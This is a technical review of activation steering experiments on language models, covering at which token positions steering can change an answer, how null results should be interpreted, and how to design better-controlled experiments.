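The experiments that tried to change answers differ most in where they steered.

| Experiment | Source of the direction | Steered positions |
|---|---|---|
| *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* | Last prompt token | Every generated token, including the answer |
| *Therefore I am. I Think* | Last position before the reasoning | Prompt processing and every generated token |
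| Assefa and Cho, choice of document in Qwen | Answer tokens | Last 32 prompt tokens, and from 4 tokens before the start of the answer to 2 after |
| Assefa and Cho, choice of document in Gemma | Answer tokens | Response only |
| Zhang and colleagues | Newest token before the verdict | The same token only |
| Shih and colleagues, function vectors | Final prompt token | Final prompt token |

If steering along a direction changes an answer and a good control does not, the model's computation is sensitive to that direction somewhere in the steered window. But if the window runs from the prompt to the answer, the change could come from steering the early state, the reasoning or the choice of the answer word. None of the experiments that changed a decision made after written reasoning steered only the state before the reasoning. Shih and colleagues steered only the end of the prompt, but in their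 word tasks the answer came immediately afterwards.

The best evidence that an early state can cause a later answer is still the patching experiment by Kudo and colleagues, who altered activations only in the prompt. However, they altered an intermediate value in a short sum, not an answer. An early "yes" or "no" that a probe can read might have the same kind of influence, but to show this, researchers would have to change only that state before the reasoning starts.

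## Why steering after the first answer token can leave the answer in place

If researchers steer only the generated tokens of an answer-first reply, the steering starts too late to affect the computation that picks the answer or any earlier state that might cause it. Steering can still change the explanation, the tone and any later restatement of the answer, but not the word that opened the reply. This follows from the order of the model's computation, so it holds whichever view of early commitment is right.

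### The position that chooses the answer

Suppose a prompt has n tokens and the reply opens with "yes" or "no". The model picks that word using the activation at position n, and the word then becomes the token at position n+1 and passes through the layers. Adding a vector from position n+1 onwards therefore can't change the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for that first word, whatever the vector's direction, layer or strength.

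At an answer margin of m, "yes" has a share of 1/(1 + e^(−m)) of the two answers' combined probability. In an invented example, the unsteered margin is 3, and the vector lowers it by 4 wherever the vector is active.

| Steering begins at | Margin when the model picks the answer | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3 | 95% |
| Position n | 3 − 4 = −1 | 27% |
| Position n+1 | 3 | 95% |

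With greedy decoding, steering from position n changes the answer from "yes" to "no", but steering with the same vector from position n+1 leaves it as "yes". With sampling, about 5% of the runs steered from n+1 produce "no", the same rate as without steering, so a few "no" answers in a small number of runs are not evidence that late steering worked.

The same reasoning applies when the answer comes later in the reply. If the first token that reveals the answer is at position a, the model predicts it from the activations at position a−1, so steering must be applied at a−1 or earlier to change it. Cox and colleagues could flip answers by steering only generated tokens because their models generated reasoning before the answer, so position a−1 was among the steered positions.

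The first generated token may also come before the answer is determined. If a model replies "(B)", the opening bracket is at position n+1, and the model predicts the letter from the activation at that position. Steering from n+1 is early enough to change the answer in this case.

### What the rest of the reply builds on

Late steering acts on every activation from n+1 onwards, so a strong vector could in principle make the model take back its answer a sentence later. But the steered tokens still attend to the prompt's unsteered cache. In the example of whether 14 + 7 + 22 + 5 is even, the cache holds the four numbers and anything the model worked out about their sum.

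A theoretical result from Zhu and Zhu helps explain why the steering position matters. They prove that, under certain conditions, adding the right vector to one existing token gives an attention head exactly the output it would have produced with an extra token in the prompt. The proof covers a single layer and holds the rest of the context fixed, and the match gets worse as the activation that reads from the steered token moves away from the one they designed the vector for. Within those limits, steering the final prompt token resembles adding a word to the question, so steering from n+1 resembles adding that word after the model has answered.

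Once the model has written its answer, the answer is part of the text, and ordinary decoding only appends tokens. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) tests a method that checks the reply during generation and, if the reply departs from the desired behaviour, returns to an earlier point and generates the text again with steering. When the researchers removed the return to an earlier point and steered only from the point of detection, a combined score for truthful and informative replies fell below the baseline. They conclude that steering after the departure is too late. The score covers whole replies, so it does not show what happened to the first word.

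Models may also tend to stay consistent with what they have written. Suppose the reply in the invented case ends with a restatement, "So the answer is", and the earlier "Yes" raises the margin there from 3 to 6. The vector shifts the margin by −4, which leaves 2 and an 88% probability of "yes". Without the earlier "Yes", the margin would be −1 and the probability 27%. How often late steering makes a reply contradict itself therefore depends partly on the strength of this tendency.

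### How one answer shifts the next

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured a related pull in 22 open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each conversation contained two different yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong wrote the first answer into the model's own turn, as "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other, and compared the log-odds of "yes" on the second question:

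coupling = log-odds(second "yes", given first "Yes") − log-odds(second "yes", given first "No")

The two versions differ in exactly one token, so that token must cause any difference in the second answer. The test covered 3,600 pairs of questions about 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. Models that can reason at length ran with thinking switched off, so they answered immediately.

The single word changed the probability of "yes" on the second question in every model, by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of them and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

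The direction of the shift was much less uniform. The coupling was positive, meaning the second answer moved the same way as the first, for 63%, 74% and 93% of pairs in the three base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. In the 19 instruction-tuned models the share ranged from 12% to 100%, and in 15 of them it was below half, so a first "Yes" often made a second "yes" less likely.

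That can be consistent. Someone who says that chess is a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But logical relations between the questions cannot explain all the results. The main experiment asked the models to answer as a member of the public taking a survey. When Armstrong told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to answer as a helpful assistant instead, the share of positive couplings rose from 12% to 81%. The first answer clearly influences later ones, but "a pull towards consistency" is a good description of this influence for only some models and prompts.

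Armstrong also looked for the source of the influence in the activations. At the answer token, the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations had a component shared across topics. Removing this shared direction from a band of layers, at every position, left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction left at least 75% in the instruction-tuned models.

This matters for late steering because an answer token at n+1 is the first token the steering affects. In one test, Armstrong took the conversations where the first answer was "No" and added the difference between "Yes" and "No" to that token's activation at a single layer. In the instruction-tuned models, this reproduced between 13% and 87% of the coupling. Late steering can therefore make a model continue partly as if it had given the other answer, while the text still shows the original answer.

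The experiment is limited evidence about explanations. Armstrong inserted the first answers, and a model might treat its own answers differently. The second question was also new. A model that has written "Yes, because" may be more likely to defend its answer than one that has moved on to another question, but the experiment did not measure this.

### Where the prompt ends

Researchers often say steering starts "after the prompt", which is ambiguous because chat templates put their own tokens between the user's text and the reply. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) numbers these tokens backwards from the end of the prompt, so each number refers to the same token however long the question is.

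Steering that begins right after the user's last word covers these template tokens. The last of them is position n, so the steering can change the first answer token. Steering that begins with the first token the model generates starts too late to change that token. The phrase "steering after the user's prompt" accurately describes both procedures.

In the original multiple-choice tests of Contrastive Activation Addition, the researchers placed the words "My answer is (" after the marker that ends the user's instruction and steered every token of that phrase. The model chose the letter A or B from the activation at the opening bracket, which was also steered. The method can fairly be described as steering generated tokens when replies are open-ended, but in these tests the steering acted just before the answer. In the timing argument, n must therefore be the last token the model processes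 before it chooses the answer, even if someone else wrote the start of the reply that contains that token.

The phrase "the first generation step" is ambiguous in the same way. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) steered only at this step in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. In their notation, the activation at step t depends on the prompt and the tokens generated before t. No tokens have been generated before the first step, so the steered activation is the one at position n. A reader could easily think the phrase means the first generated token, at n+1, and wrongly conclude that steering there changed the answers.

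*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) states more precisely where steering was applied. The researchers built a vector from pairs of prompts, one with a wrong answer suggested by the user and one without. They added it only at the final non-padding prompt token, before the model had generated any answer token, and did not add it again during decoding. Software that processes several prompts together pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens, so the last position may not contain any of the prompt. The researchers chose the layer and strength by the margin between the correct answer and the suggested one, which the model computes at the same position they steered.

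### Comparing early and late positions

How strongly a steering vector can usefully be applied depends on which tokens receive it. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried four placements on Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat, with replies of up to 32 tokens. For each placement, they looked for the smallest strength at which most outputs began to turn into nonsense or repetition.

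| Steered tokens | Limit for Gemma | Limit for LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

A steering strength of 5 reaches the limit when applied to the whole prompt, but is only a tenth or a sixteenth of the limit at the last prompt token. If placements are compared at one fixed strength, steering could therefore seem to fail because of its timing when it was actually too weak. The number of steered tokens does not explain the limits on its own, because the limit for a single prompt token was no higher than for the whole output.

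These limits mark the point at which the text becomes incoherent, not the point at which an answer changes. In each model, steering the last prompt token had the same limit as steering all output tokens. But when the reply to a yes/no question begins with the answer, only steering the last prompt token could change that first word.

Steering closer to the answer is also not always more effective. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) found this in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, where they had models write multiple-choice questions. Models doing this tend to put the correct answer under one letter more often than the others. The researchers took 200 questions where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had made A the correct option, then steered one token of the question towards B before the model wrote the options. Steering the second-to-last token of the question moved the correct answer to B in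 up to 22% of cases, compared with 8 to 10% for strong random vectors. Steering the last token moved it in at most 16 to 17% of cases.

Tang and colleagues suspect that the last token is a poor place to build a vector because it is usually a question mark, whose activations vary little from question to question. Both positions in the experiment come before the answer, so it does not directly test late steering. The steering also rewrote some of the questions, turning one about the world's largest desert into one about the largest continent, so the answer letter sometimes changed because the question had changed.

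Other experiments show that the first generated token can have a large effect on accuracy. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve a model's mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector for the last layer mostly raised the probability of "To" as the first generated token. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

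In Llama3.1-8B the favoured word was "Step", and the vector's overall effect was smaller. With greedy decoding, adding the word to the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest this is because the vector stays active at every position and also disturbs later steps.

A vector added after the last layer cannot alter the cache, because no later layer computes keys and values from the shifted activation. It can influence later text only through the tokens it helps select. This experiment therefore isolates one of the two routes that Zhu and Zhu could not separate, and shows that changing one opening word can account for much of a steering effect. The same vector applied only from n+1 would miss the token it affects most.

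He and colleagues obtained even larger changes by steering position n alone. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features, to find features that are more active when a model is asked to reason step by step. They then boosted one or a few of these features in prompts that asked for a direct answer. The table gives results for four of their six models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

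| Model | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering | Average tokens without steering | Average tokens with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% | 73.3% | 17 | 83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% | 88.8% | 12 | 53 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% | 74.0% | 6 | 243 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 32 | 141 |

The steering acted at a single position, but it led the models to write out their working before they answered, so the answer began later and could draw on that working. Gemma-3-4B's unsteered replies averaged only 6 tokens, so steering that began after the answer would have had almost nothing to change. Reasoning did not help everywhere. On GPQA-Diamond, steering lengthened Llama-3.1-8B's replies from an average of 2 tokens to 43, but its accuracy stayed at about 28%.

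Work on vision-language models, which take images as well as text, also favours early steering. *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* describes a method that steers once, during prompt processing, by editing the keys and values in the cache. The paper argues that steering only during decoding can make the remaining hallucinations worse, because each error becomes part of the text that the model continues. It reports that the method reduces hallucination, and that adding decoding-stage steering reduces it further. The argument is about errors that build up over a reply, not about the first word, and the further reduction suggests that steering during decoding has useful effects of its own.

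### The missing direct comparison

A direct test of late steering would compare two runs with the same vector, layer and strength, one steered from position n and the other from position n+1. It would score the answer, the explanation and the tone separately. No published experiment appears to have done this.

Several studies come close. *Right Token, Right Time* holds the direction, layer, strength and decoding settings fixed and varies only which tokens are steered, but it measures toxicity, fear and sadness. Gao and colleagues steered on both sides of the boundary and scored whether a target concept appeared in coherent text. The study by He and colleagues measured accuracy and length. Zhu and Zhu compared only steering windows that began at the final prompt token.

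Because of how these models generate text, steering from n+1 cannot change the first generated token, and an experiment could only confirm that the code steers where it is supposed to. The missing experiment matters more for the claim that the explanation and tone change while the answer stays the same, which is empirical and has only indirect evidence. Steering during generation can clearly change a reply's content and mood, but nobody seems to have measured how often the rest of a late-steered reply still supports its first word.

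A developer's forum post, *LLaVA Steering*, describes something like the expected pattern. The developer steered the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B only during decoding, to make it attend more to the image. This reduced invented objects in captions, but the model kept wrongly answering "Yes" when asked whether an absent object was in the picture. The developer asks whether prompt processing had already fixed the answer. The post gives no figures and also suggests that the model may treat strong attention to any part of the image as a sign that the object is there, so the experiment still needs to be run.

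### Replies that change their answer later

The timing argument applies only to tokens the model has already generated. A reply can still open with "Yes" and end with "so the answer is no", and some models correct themselves partway through.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked models for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards irrelevant topics at every generated token. In one reply, Llama-3.3-70B began by explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again, although the steering was still active. Another language model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

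Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in 3.8% of 4,877 steered replies, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. None of 7,892 replies without steering contained a restart. When Llama-3.3-70B was prompted to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, its rate of successful recovery rose to 14.8%.

The text itself seems to trigger most of these corrections. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it tried to correct itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. Under steering, it tried in 2 to 3% of cases, and about half of those attempts succeeded. Steering seems to hinder correction once the text is off topic. All the tasks were open-ended explanations, so the experiment does not show how often a model would reverse a "yes".

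Reasoning models reconsider far more often. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* steers three 32-billion-parameter models from a point just after they propose an answer in the thinking section. Steering towards high confidence reduced the number of further proposals by an average of 4.18 and shortened the response by about 1,300 tokens. Steering towards low confidence added 4.75 proposals and about 2,500 tokens.

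Accuracy changed little whether steering made the models reconsider much more or much less, probably because they usually came back to the same answer. Without steering, 84 to 89% of responses contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed five to nine times on average. Some answers may still have changed under steering, with changes from right to wrong offsetting changes from wrong to right. The interventions came after an earlier proposal but before the final answer, so they could still have changed the final answer under the timing argument.

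Whether an answer counts as changed can also depend on the grader. Suppose that late steering turns "Yes, because the sum is 48" into "Yes, because the sum is 47, which is odd." A parser that reads the first word records "yes" in both cases. A language model that grades the whole reply may record "no" for the second, because its explanation implies that the sum is not even. That grade would suggest that late steering had flipped the answer, when it had changed only the explanation. The judge that McKenzie and colleagues used splits each reply into attempts and scores each one separately. For a yes/no question, the equivalent would be to record the opening and closing answers separately.

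## What a failed steering experiment shows, and how to design a better one

Steering can leave every answer unchanged even when the chosen direction is relevant to the answer. This happens if the steering starts after the answer, and at least six other problems can also hide the direction's effect. Each possible explanation can be checked with a specific observation.

| Why the answers did not change | Observation that would expose it |
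|---|---|
| The direction is irrelevant | In a test that works with other vectors, this one moves the answer margin no more than random vectors do |
| The window is too late | The same vector changes answers when steering starts earlier |
| The layer is wrong | The same vector changes answers at another layer |
| The strength is too low | The margin moves the intended way, and moves further as the strength grows |
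| The model has redundant pathways | Answers change only when steering covers more positions or layers at once |
| The answer margin is large | Answers change on questions with small margins but not on the others |
| The code is faulty | A vector that should certainly work also fails, or the activations are identical with and without steering |
| The scoring is insensitive | A person who reads the replies finds changes that the scorer missed |

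Several of these problems can occur together, so fixing one may still leave the result at zero.

### How a relevant direction can seem to do nothing

Strength is easy to get wrong because it has no natural unit. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes steering in seven training runs. At one fixed strength, steering had exactly zero effect in two of them. When the researchers set the strength relative to the average length of each model's activations, the rate of incorrect answers changed in all seven. But the new strengths were one and two times that average length, which is very large. The researchers warn that their scorer is unreliable on degenerate text, so some of the new effects may be broken replies that the scorer counted as wrong answers.

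Steering can also produce a null result because of the layer or the tokens chosen. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) steered persona-related features in Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. They left out layer 29 because preliminary steering there had little effect, with only five layers left to process the change. They also found features that make a role-playing model drop its character and speak as an AI assistant. Once the role play was under way, these features worked only if the steering covered part of a later user message. Steering only the model's replies would have made the features seem to have no effect.

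Steering that starts before the answer can also fail. Some experimental models reason in continuous vectors instead of words, then switch to writing. According to *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026), steering those vectors barely changed the text that followed. The models' token probabilities changed abruptly at the switch, whereas ordinary written reasoning approached the answer more smoothly.

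A model may also correct for the steering. In a study of recovery from steering, McKenzie and colleagues took features from layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B but steered at layer 33, because this gave better results that were easier to interpret. They suspect that steering earlier leaves the model more computation to correct the change. A lower layer thus gives the vector more layers to spread through, but the model may also use those layers to undo its effect.

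Even a well-chosen vector will fail on some questions. Gao and colleagues argue that a vector averaged over many examples deviates from the ideal direction for any given input. They can estimate the size of the deviation but not whether it will help or hinder, so a null result on a handful of questions is weak evidence about the rest.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a way to diagnose individual failures. In the most common type, which made up 30 to 90% of failures depending on the model family, the prompt's activation points away from the steering direction. The paper concludes that the model does not encode the concept for that prompt. This diagnosis may mislead on yes/no questions. If a model is about to answer "no", its activation should point away from a "yes" direction because that direction is relevant.

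### How far a null result should change someone's mind

Suppose that a researcher considers a direction equally likely to be relevant or irrelevant, then runs an experiment and gets a null result. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) An irrelevant direction gives a null 98% of the time, since an occasional chance change will look like an effect. A relevant direction steered late gives a null 90% of the time, because a few replies state or revise their answer after the steering begins. The probability that the direction is irrelevant is then

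(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.52

The experiment has moved the researcher from 50% to 52%. If a well-timed, validated test would miss a relevant direction only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives

(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.91

How strongly a null result suggests that a direction is irrelevant depends on how much more often irrelevant directions produce null results than relevant ones do. The table adds two cases in which the experimental setup may not work.

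| Experiment | Null if irrelevant | Null if relevant | Probability of irrelevance after a null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late steering | 98% | 90% | 52% |
| Well timed and validated | 98% | 10% | 91% |
| Well timed, with a 20% chance of a hidden fault that always gives a null | 98.4% | 28% | 78% |
| Apparatus that cannot change any answer | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A researcher's confidence after the experiment also depends on their confidence before it. A researcher who was 80% confident that the direction was relevant would still be 79% confident after the null result from late steering, but only 29% confident after the null result from well-timed steering.

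Repeating an experiment does not rule out a flaw that every run shares. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models, at six strengths, along directions that probes associated with factual errors. None of the 42 combinations corrected a wrong answer. The models ranged from 117 million to 7 billion parameters, so the result does not depend on one unusual model. But every run steered one position at one layer, and if that choice was wrong, it could have caused all 42 failures. The paper says its experiments cannot distinguish a direction with no causal role from badly chosen settings.

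### An experiment that failed its own check

Han and colleagues' probes could predict the next option a model would name but not its final answer. The researchers also tried to change the model's answers to their DecisionDepth puzzles by steering at layer 20 along the direction that most increased a probe's preference for a chosen candidate. They used separate examples to set the steering strength in advance, at 0.4 times the length of the activation.

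Before drawing any conclusions, they tested their method at the answer slot, where the model is about to write its answer, by steering towards a different candidate. If the method can change an answer anywhere, it should be able to do so there, but it changed none of the 400 answers.

The same steering changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases when applied just before the model named a wrong candidate, so the code had some effect. Replaying the responses without steering reproduced the original next mention 99.75% of the time, so the replay was sound. The researchers had decided beforehand that a failed check would make the experiment uninterpretable, so they drew no conclusion from it in either direction.

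The result of 0 changes in 400 attempts is a precise measurement of this particular procedure. If the true rate of change were above about 0.75%, the chance of seeing no changes in 400 attempts would be less than 5%. The result does not show why the procedure failed. By the answer slot, the model had written out its reasoning, and its answer may have been far ahead of the alternatives. The probe's direction may have captured only part of what the model uses, or the push may have been too weak. Measuring the answer's margin over the alternatives would have helped, because a drop from 12 to 9 would suggest a different problem than a margin that stayed at 12.

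They then tried a stronger intervention, which they had labelled exploratory in advance. Just before the model named candidate B, they replaced the whole layer-20 activation with the one from just before it named candidate C in the same response.

| Activation copied in | Next mention became C | Next mention stayed B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.8% |
| From just before C | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| From a random position | 8.6% | 52.4% |
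| From another mention of B | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Noise of matched size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

The controls show that the swap carried the candidate's identity. A random activation from the same response often disturbed the next mention but rarely produced C. Yet the final answer changed in only 0.5% of the swapped runs, compared with 0.3% of runs without a swap.

Other explanations fit this result as well as the idea that the next mention and the final answer are separate. The activation just before a name has to contain whatever the later layers need to write that name, so the 70% is close to what one would expect. The answer depends on rules that were still in the prompt, so a model that wrote about C before B could still apply them and reach the same answer. That would happen whether the written reasoning produces the answer or the model had already settled it at positions the swap did not touch.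 Han and colleagues also did not decide beforehand how small a change would count as no effect. They say that the question needs a new intervention, with a positive control that passes and a threshold for no effect set in advance.

### A control that passed after rewording

A positive control can fail for reasons unrelated to the model under study. *Committed Before Reasoning*, from July 2026, gives an example, though with a tool that reads activations and does not steer. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, Qwen3-8B nearly always recommended walking, although driving is the only sensible answer because the car has to be there.

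The tool, called an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. As a positive control, the researcher gave it activations from the words in which Qwen3-8B recommended walking. The recommendation was right there, so the oracle should have found it. The activations stayed the same while the question varied:

| Question to the oracle | Correct readings |
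|---|---|
| Open question about which answer the model will give | 2 of 16 |
| Open question about what the model recommends | 7 of 16 |
| Choice between "walk" and "drive" | 11 of 16 |

The researcher had decided in advance that about 10 of 16 would count as a pass. With the first wording, failing to find the answer earlier in the response would have meant nothing, because the oracle could not find it even in the answer itself. Each change to a measuring tool therefore needs its own control.

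The control that passed was also one-sided. On activations from unrelated prompts, the oracle's output was "drive" in 19 of 23 clear readings. A reading of "walk" is therefore informative, but "drive" may only be the tool's default. Similarly, a yes/no scorer that tends towards "yes" would need a separate check for each answer.

The scoring also nearly led to a false conclusion. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, thinking seemed to reduce the rate of wrong answers. But of the 35 thinking responses scored as giving no recommendation, 31 had run out of tokens before the reply began. When the researcher raised the limit to 4,096, the benefit disappeared. Steering often lengthens reasoning, so a tight limit could make a longer response look like a changed answer, or hide a real change.

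### A board game in which the layer mattered

The choice of layer decided the outcome in an October 2026 study of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning to choose the best move. They then built 100 pairs of boards. The two boards in each pair differed only in the position of one opposing piece, but each had a different single best move.

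They ran the model on one board and replaced its activation at the answer position with the activation from the paired board. Without patching, the model played the best move for the board in its prompt in 72 of 100 cases and the paired board's best move in 10. After patching at layer 25 of 28, it played the paired board's best move in 66. Activations from an unrelated board transferred that board's move in only 12 cases, so the effect depended on which board the activations came from.

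The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 did not change the model's behaviour. Someone who tested only those layers would have found no effect at any of them and might have concluded that activations at the answer position do not matter.

Nagar and Tan conclude that the late layers carry the decision. Their result shows that replacing the activation at layer 25 is enough to change the move, but not that the middle layers contribute nothing. After a patch at a middle layer, later layers can still attend to the original prompt and may undo the patch, as with the single-layer copies that Shih and colleagues made. The middle layers might also contribute at the board-description tokens, which the patch did not change.

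In the same study, Nagar and Tan steered during generation along a direction that separates boards where X moves next from boards where O does. The model writes X's moves as the numbers 1 to 9 and O's as 10 to 18, so a change of turn would be easy to see. They tried six layers and several strengths, and the turn never changed. Random vectors of the same length disrupted the output at extreme strengths, which shows that the steering method did affect the computation.

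That is a useful check on the code, but it is not a positive control, because breaking the output is easier than redirecting it. The prompt also states whose turn it is. Because the steering was applied during generation, the unsteered prompt may have stayed in the cache, and the model could have read the correct turn from it each time. The null result is therefore good evidence that this direction does not control the move by itself, but only weak evidence that the model does not use it.

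The best layer for an intervention probably depends on the kind of intervention and the behaviour it targets. This may explain why patching worked at layer 25 while Danilov and colleagues found that steering at late layers had a weak effect. A patch replaces the complete activation, including whatever the last few layers turn into a move, whereas a persona vector adds one component that the remaining layers still have to turn into a different style of writing.

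### Predicting failure from the first tokens

Researchers can sometimes tell that a steering attempt is failing before the reply is complete. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.42 million replies from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, steering towards 150 concepts such as using emojis, giving a warning or adopting a persona. A language model labelled each reply as under-steered (the concept was missing), successful, or over-steered (the reply no longer addressed the prompt coherently).

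Averaged over all strengths, steering succeeded only 10.7% to 23.2% of the time, depending on the model and the type of vector. As the strength rose, success first increased and then fell, and some concepts went from under-steered to over-steered within a narrow range of strengths. In two of the models, vectors taken from a trained probe needed about 20 times the strength of vectors built by subtracting averages, so an experimenter who reused a strength from one method with the other could easily get a null result.

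Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the first few generated tokens. They ran the same tokens through the model with and without steering, and measured how far and in which direction the activations shifted. For average-difference vectors, the classifier scored about 0.8 on concepts from its training data and 0.72 on new ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For probe vectors, it scored between 0.65 and 0.69 on new concepts. More than 75% of the predictive weight came from the first two tokens, and the direction of the shift mattered more than its size.

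The classifier recognised 87 to 93% of over-steered replies, but it mislabelled 20 to 37% of the successful ones as under-steered. A prediction of failure is therefore a reason to adjust the strength, not a result in itself. By testing up to 20 of the strengths the classifier ranked highest, the researchers recovered about 98% of the success of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens.

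These results concern style and content, and we don't know whether they extend to yes/no answers. In a reply that starts with the answer, there would be little left to predict, because the first generated token is already the answer. The labels also don't show why steering failed, since the classifier could label a reply under-steered whether the vector was irrelevant, applied too late or too weak.

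### A more decisive experiment

He and colleagues came closest to measuring a timing curve. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards step-by-step reasoning at a single generation step, varied which step it was, and found that earlier steering worked better. When they boosted only the strongest feature, the effect fell sharply after the first step, and results soon approached the unsteered level. The effect faded gradually when they boosted ten features together, so a timing curve measured with one vector may not hold for another.

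A direct test of when an answer is settled would take one vector and apply it in different windows. As before, n is the last prompt token and a is the first token of the answer. The windows are:

- the whole prompt, from position 1 to n
- the last prompt token, n
- the reasoning only, from n+1 until the model begins the answer phrase, such as "Verdict:"
- the answer slot, a−1
- the text from the answer onwards, starting at a

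Ending the reasoning window before the answer phrase addresses the gap that Cox and colleagues acknowledged, which arose because they kept steering through the answer. Steering changes the length of the reasoning, so the software has to detect the answer phrase as the model writes it. The experiment should also include an answer-first version of each question, in which a−1 is the last prompt token and there is no reasoning window.

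Testing the same model on two tasks would make the experiment more informative. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's preference usually stabilised early when it compared two sums, but stabilised shortly before the verdict in the parity task. If one model shows different timing on the two tasks with the same setup, the setup alone can't explain the difference.

The vector should come from the same prompt format as the test, because Zhang and colleagues' probes transferred poorly to a reworded prompt. Even then, a vector built at the end of the prompt may not suit tokens in the middle of a calculation, so a second version of the experiment should build a separate vector for each window. If the shared vector fails in the reasoning window but the window's own vector succeeds, the first failure was due to the vector's direction rather than the timing of the steering.

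The experimenter should choose layers using questions outside the final test. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* chooses them by the answer margin and also tries the vector in both directions. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses less compute by starting with the layers where activations for the two behaviours are furthest apart. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered most of the gain from the best layer. In open-ended text, the result depended on which tokens had supplied the training activations, so a layer that works for the answer may not work for the explanation.

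A fair comparison needs a separate steering strength for each window, because Gao and colleagues found that the highest usable strength for the whole prompt is a tenth or less of that for the last prompt token. For each window, the experimenter could find the highest strength that leaves, say, 95% of replies coherent, then test that strength, half of it and a quarter of it. Plotting the margin against the strength would show whether a null result came from a flat response or from one that was still growing when the text began to break down.

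*VERS* (2026) provides a good example of a random-vector baseline. Its method steers a reasoning model at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer. Steering reduced the share of sixth to tenth paragraphs that began with an expression of doubt from 41.8% to 0.4%. Random vectors of the same length, added at the same places, left that share close to normal.

Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. *SteerCheck* (2026) analyses interventions matched on KL divergence, a measure of how far they shift the model's output probabilities. The experiment should include at least one baseline matched this way. It should also include meaningful vectors built for unrelated tasks, because some of these worked as well as the intended vector in Shih and colleagues' Qwen experiment.

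A positive control should be about as difficult as the effect being tested. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that steering did not correct a model's answers to medical questions. The researchers then used the same code to successfully change how often the model refused requests. They call this control a lower bound because it shows that the code runs, but not that the method could correct an answer that depends on many steps of reasoning.

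A suitable control for the answer slot is to copy in the late-layer activation from a question with the opposite answer, as Nagar and Tan did. For the prompt, the experimenter could patch an intermediate value in a short sum, which Kudo and colleagues showed changes the answer. For the reasoning window, the experimenter could patch a subtotal just after the model has written it, as Shih and colleagues did in models trained to track a state.

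With greedy decoding, steering in the window that begins at position a can't change the first answer token. If that token changes, either the code starts steering too early or the scorer is reading the wrong part of the reply.

**Measurements.** The experiment should record the answer margin as well as the number of flipped answers. A vector that lowers the margin by 1 will flip an answer with a margin of 0.5 but not one with a margin of 3, so the questions should cover a wide range of margins. There should also be enough questions to detect a low flip rate. If no answers flip in 59 questions, the true flip rate is probably below 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 questions with no flips.

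Experiments should score the answer, the explanation and the tone separately. In an example from *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026), Gemma was asked whether it would make a statement about being very organised. Without steering, it replied in a flat tone that it would not, but when steered it replied enthusiastically that it would. The study scored the change as a rise in emotional tone from 0 to 2, but the answer had also reversed, which a tone score alone would miss. For each reply, the scorer should record the opening answer, the closing answer, whether the explanation supports each of them, and the tone. Incoherent and truncated replies should have their own category.

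Zhu and Zhu leave open how a brief intervention keeps its influence after it stops. Two extra runs would address this question. In one, the experimenter gives the unsteered model the reasoning written under steering, as plain text. If the answer still changes, the text is enough to carry the effect. In the other, the experimenter steers the prompt but forces the model to use its original, unsteered reasoning. If the answer still changes, the effect can reach it through the key-value cache alone.

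### What the three views predict

The table assumes that the model reasons before it answers and that the vector comes from a probe for the final answer.

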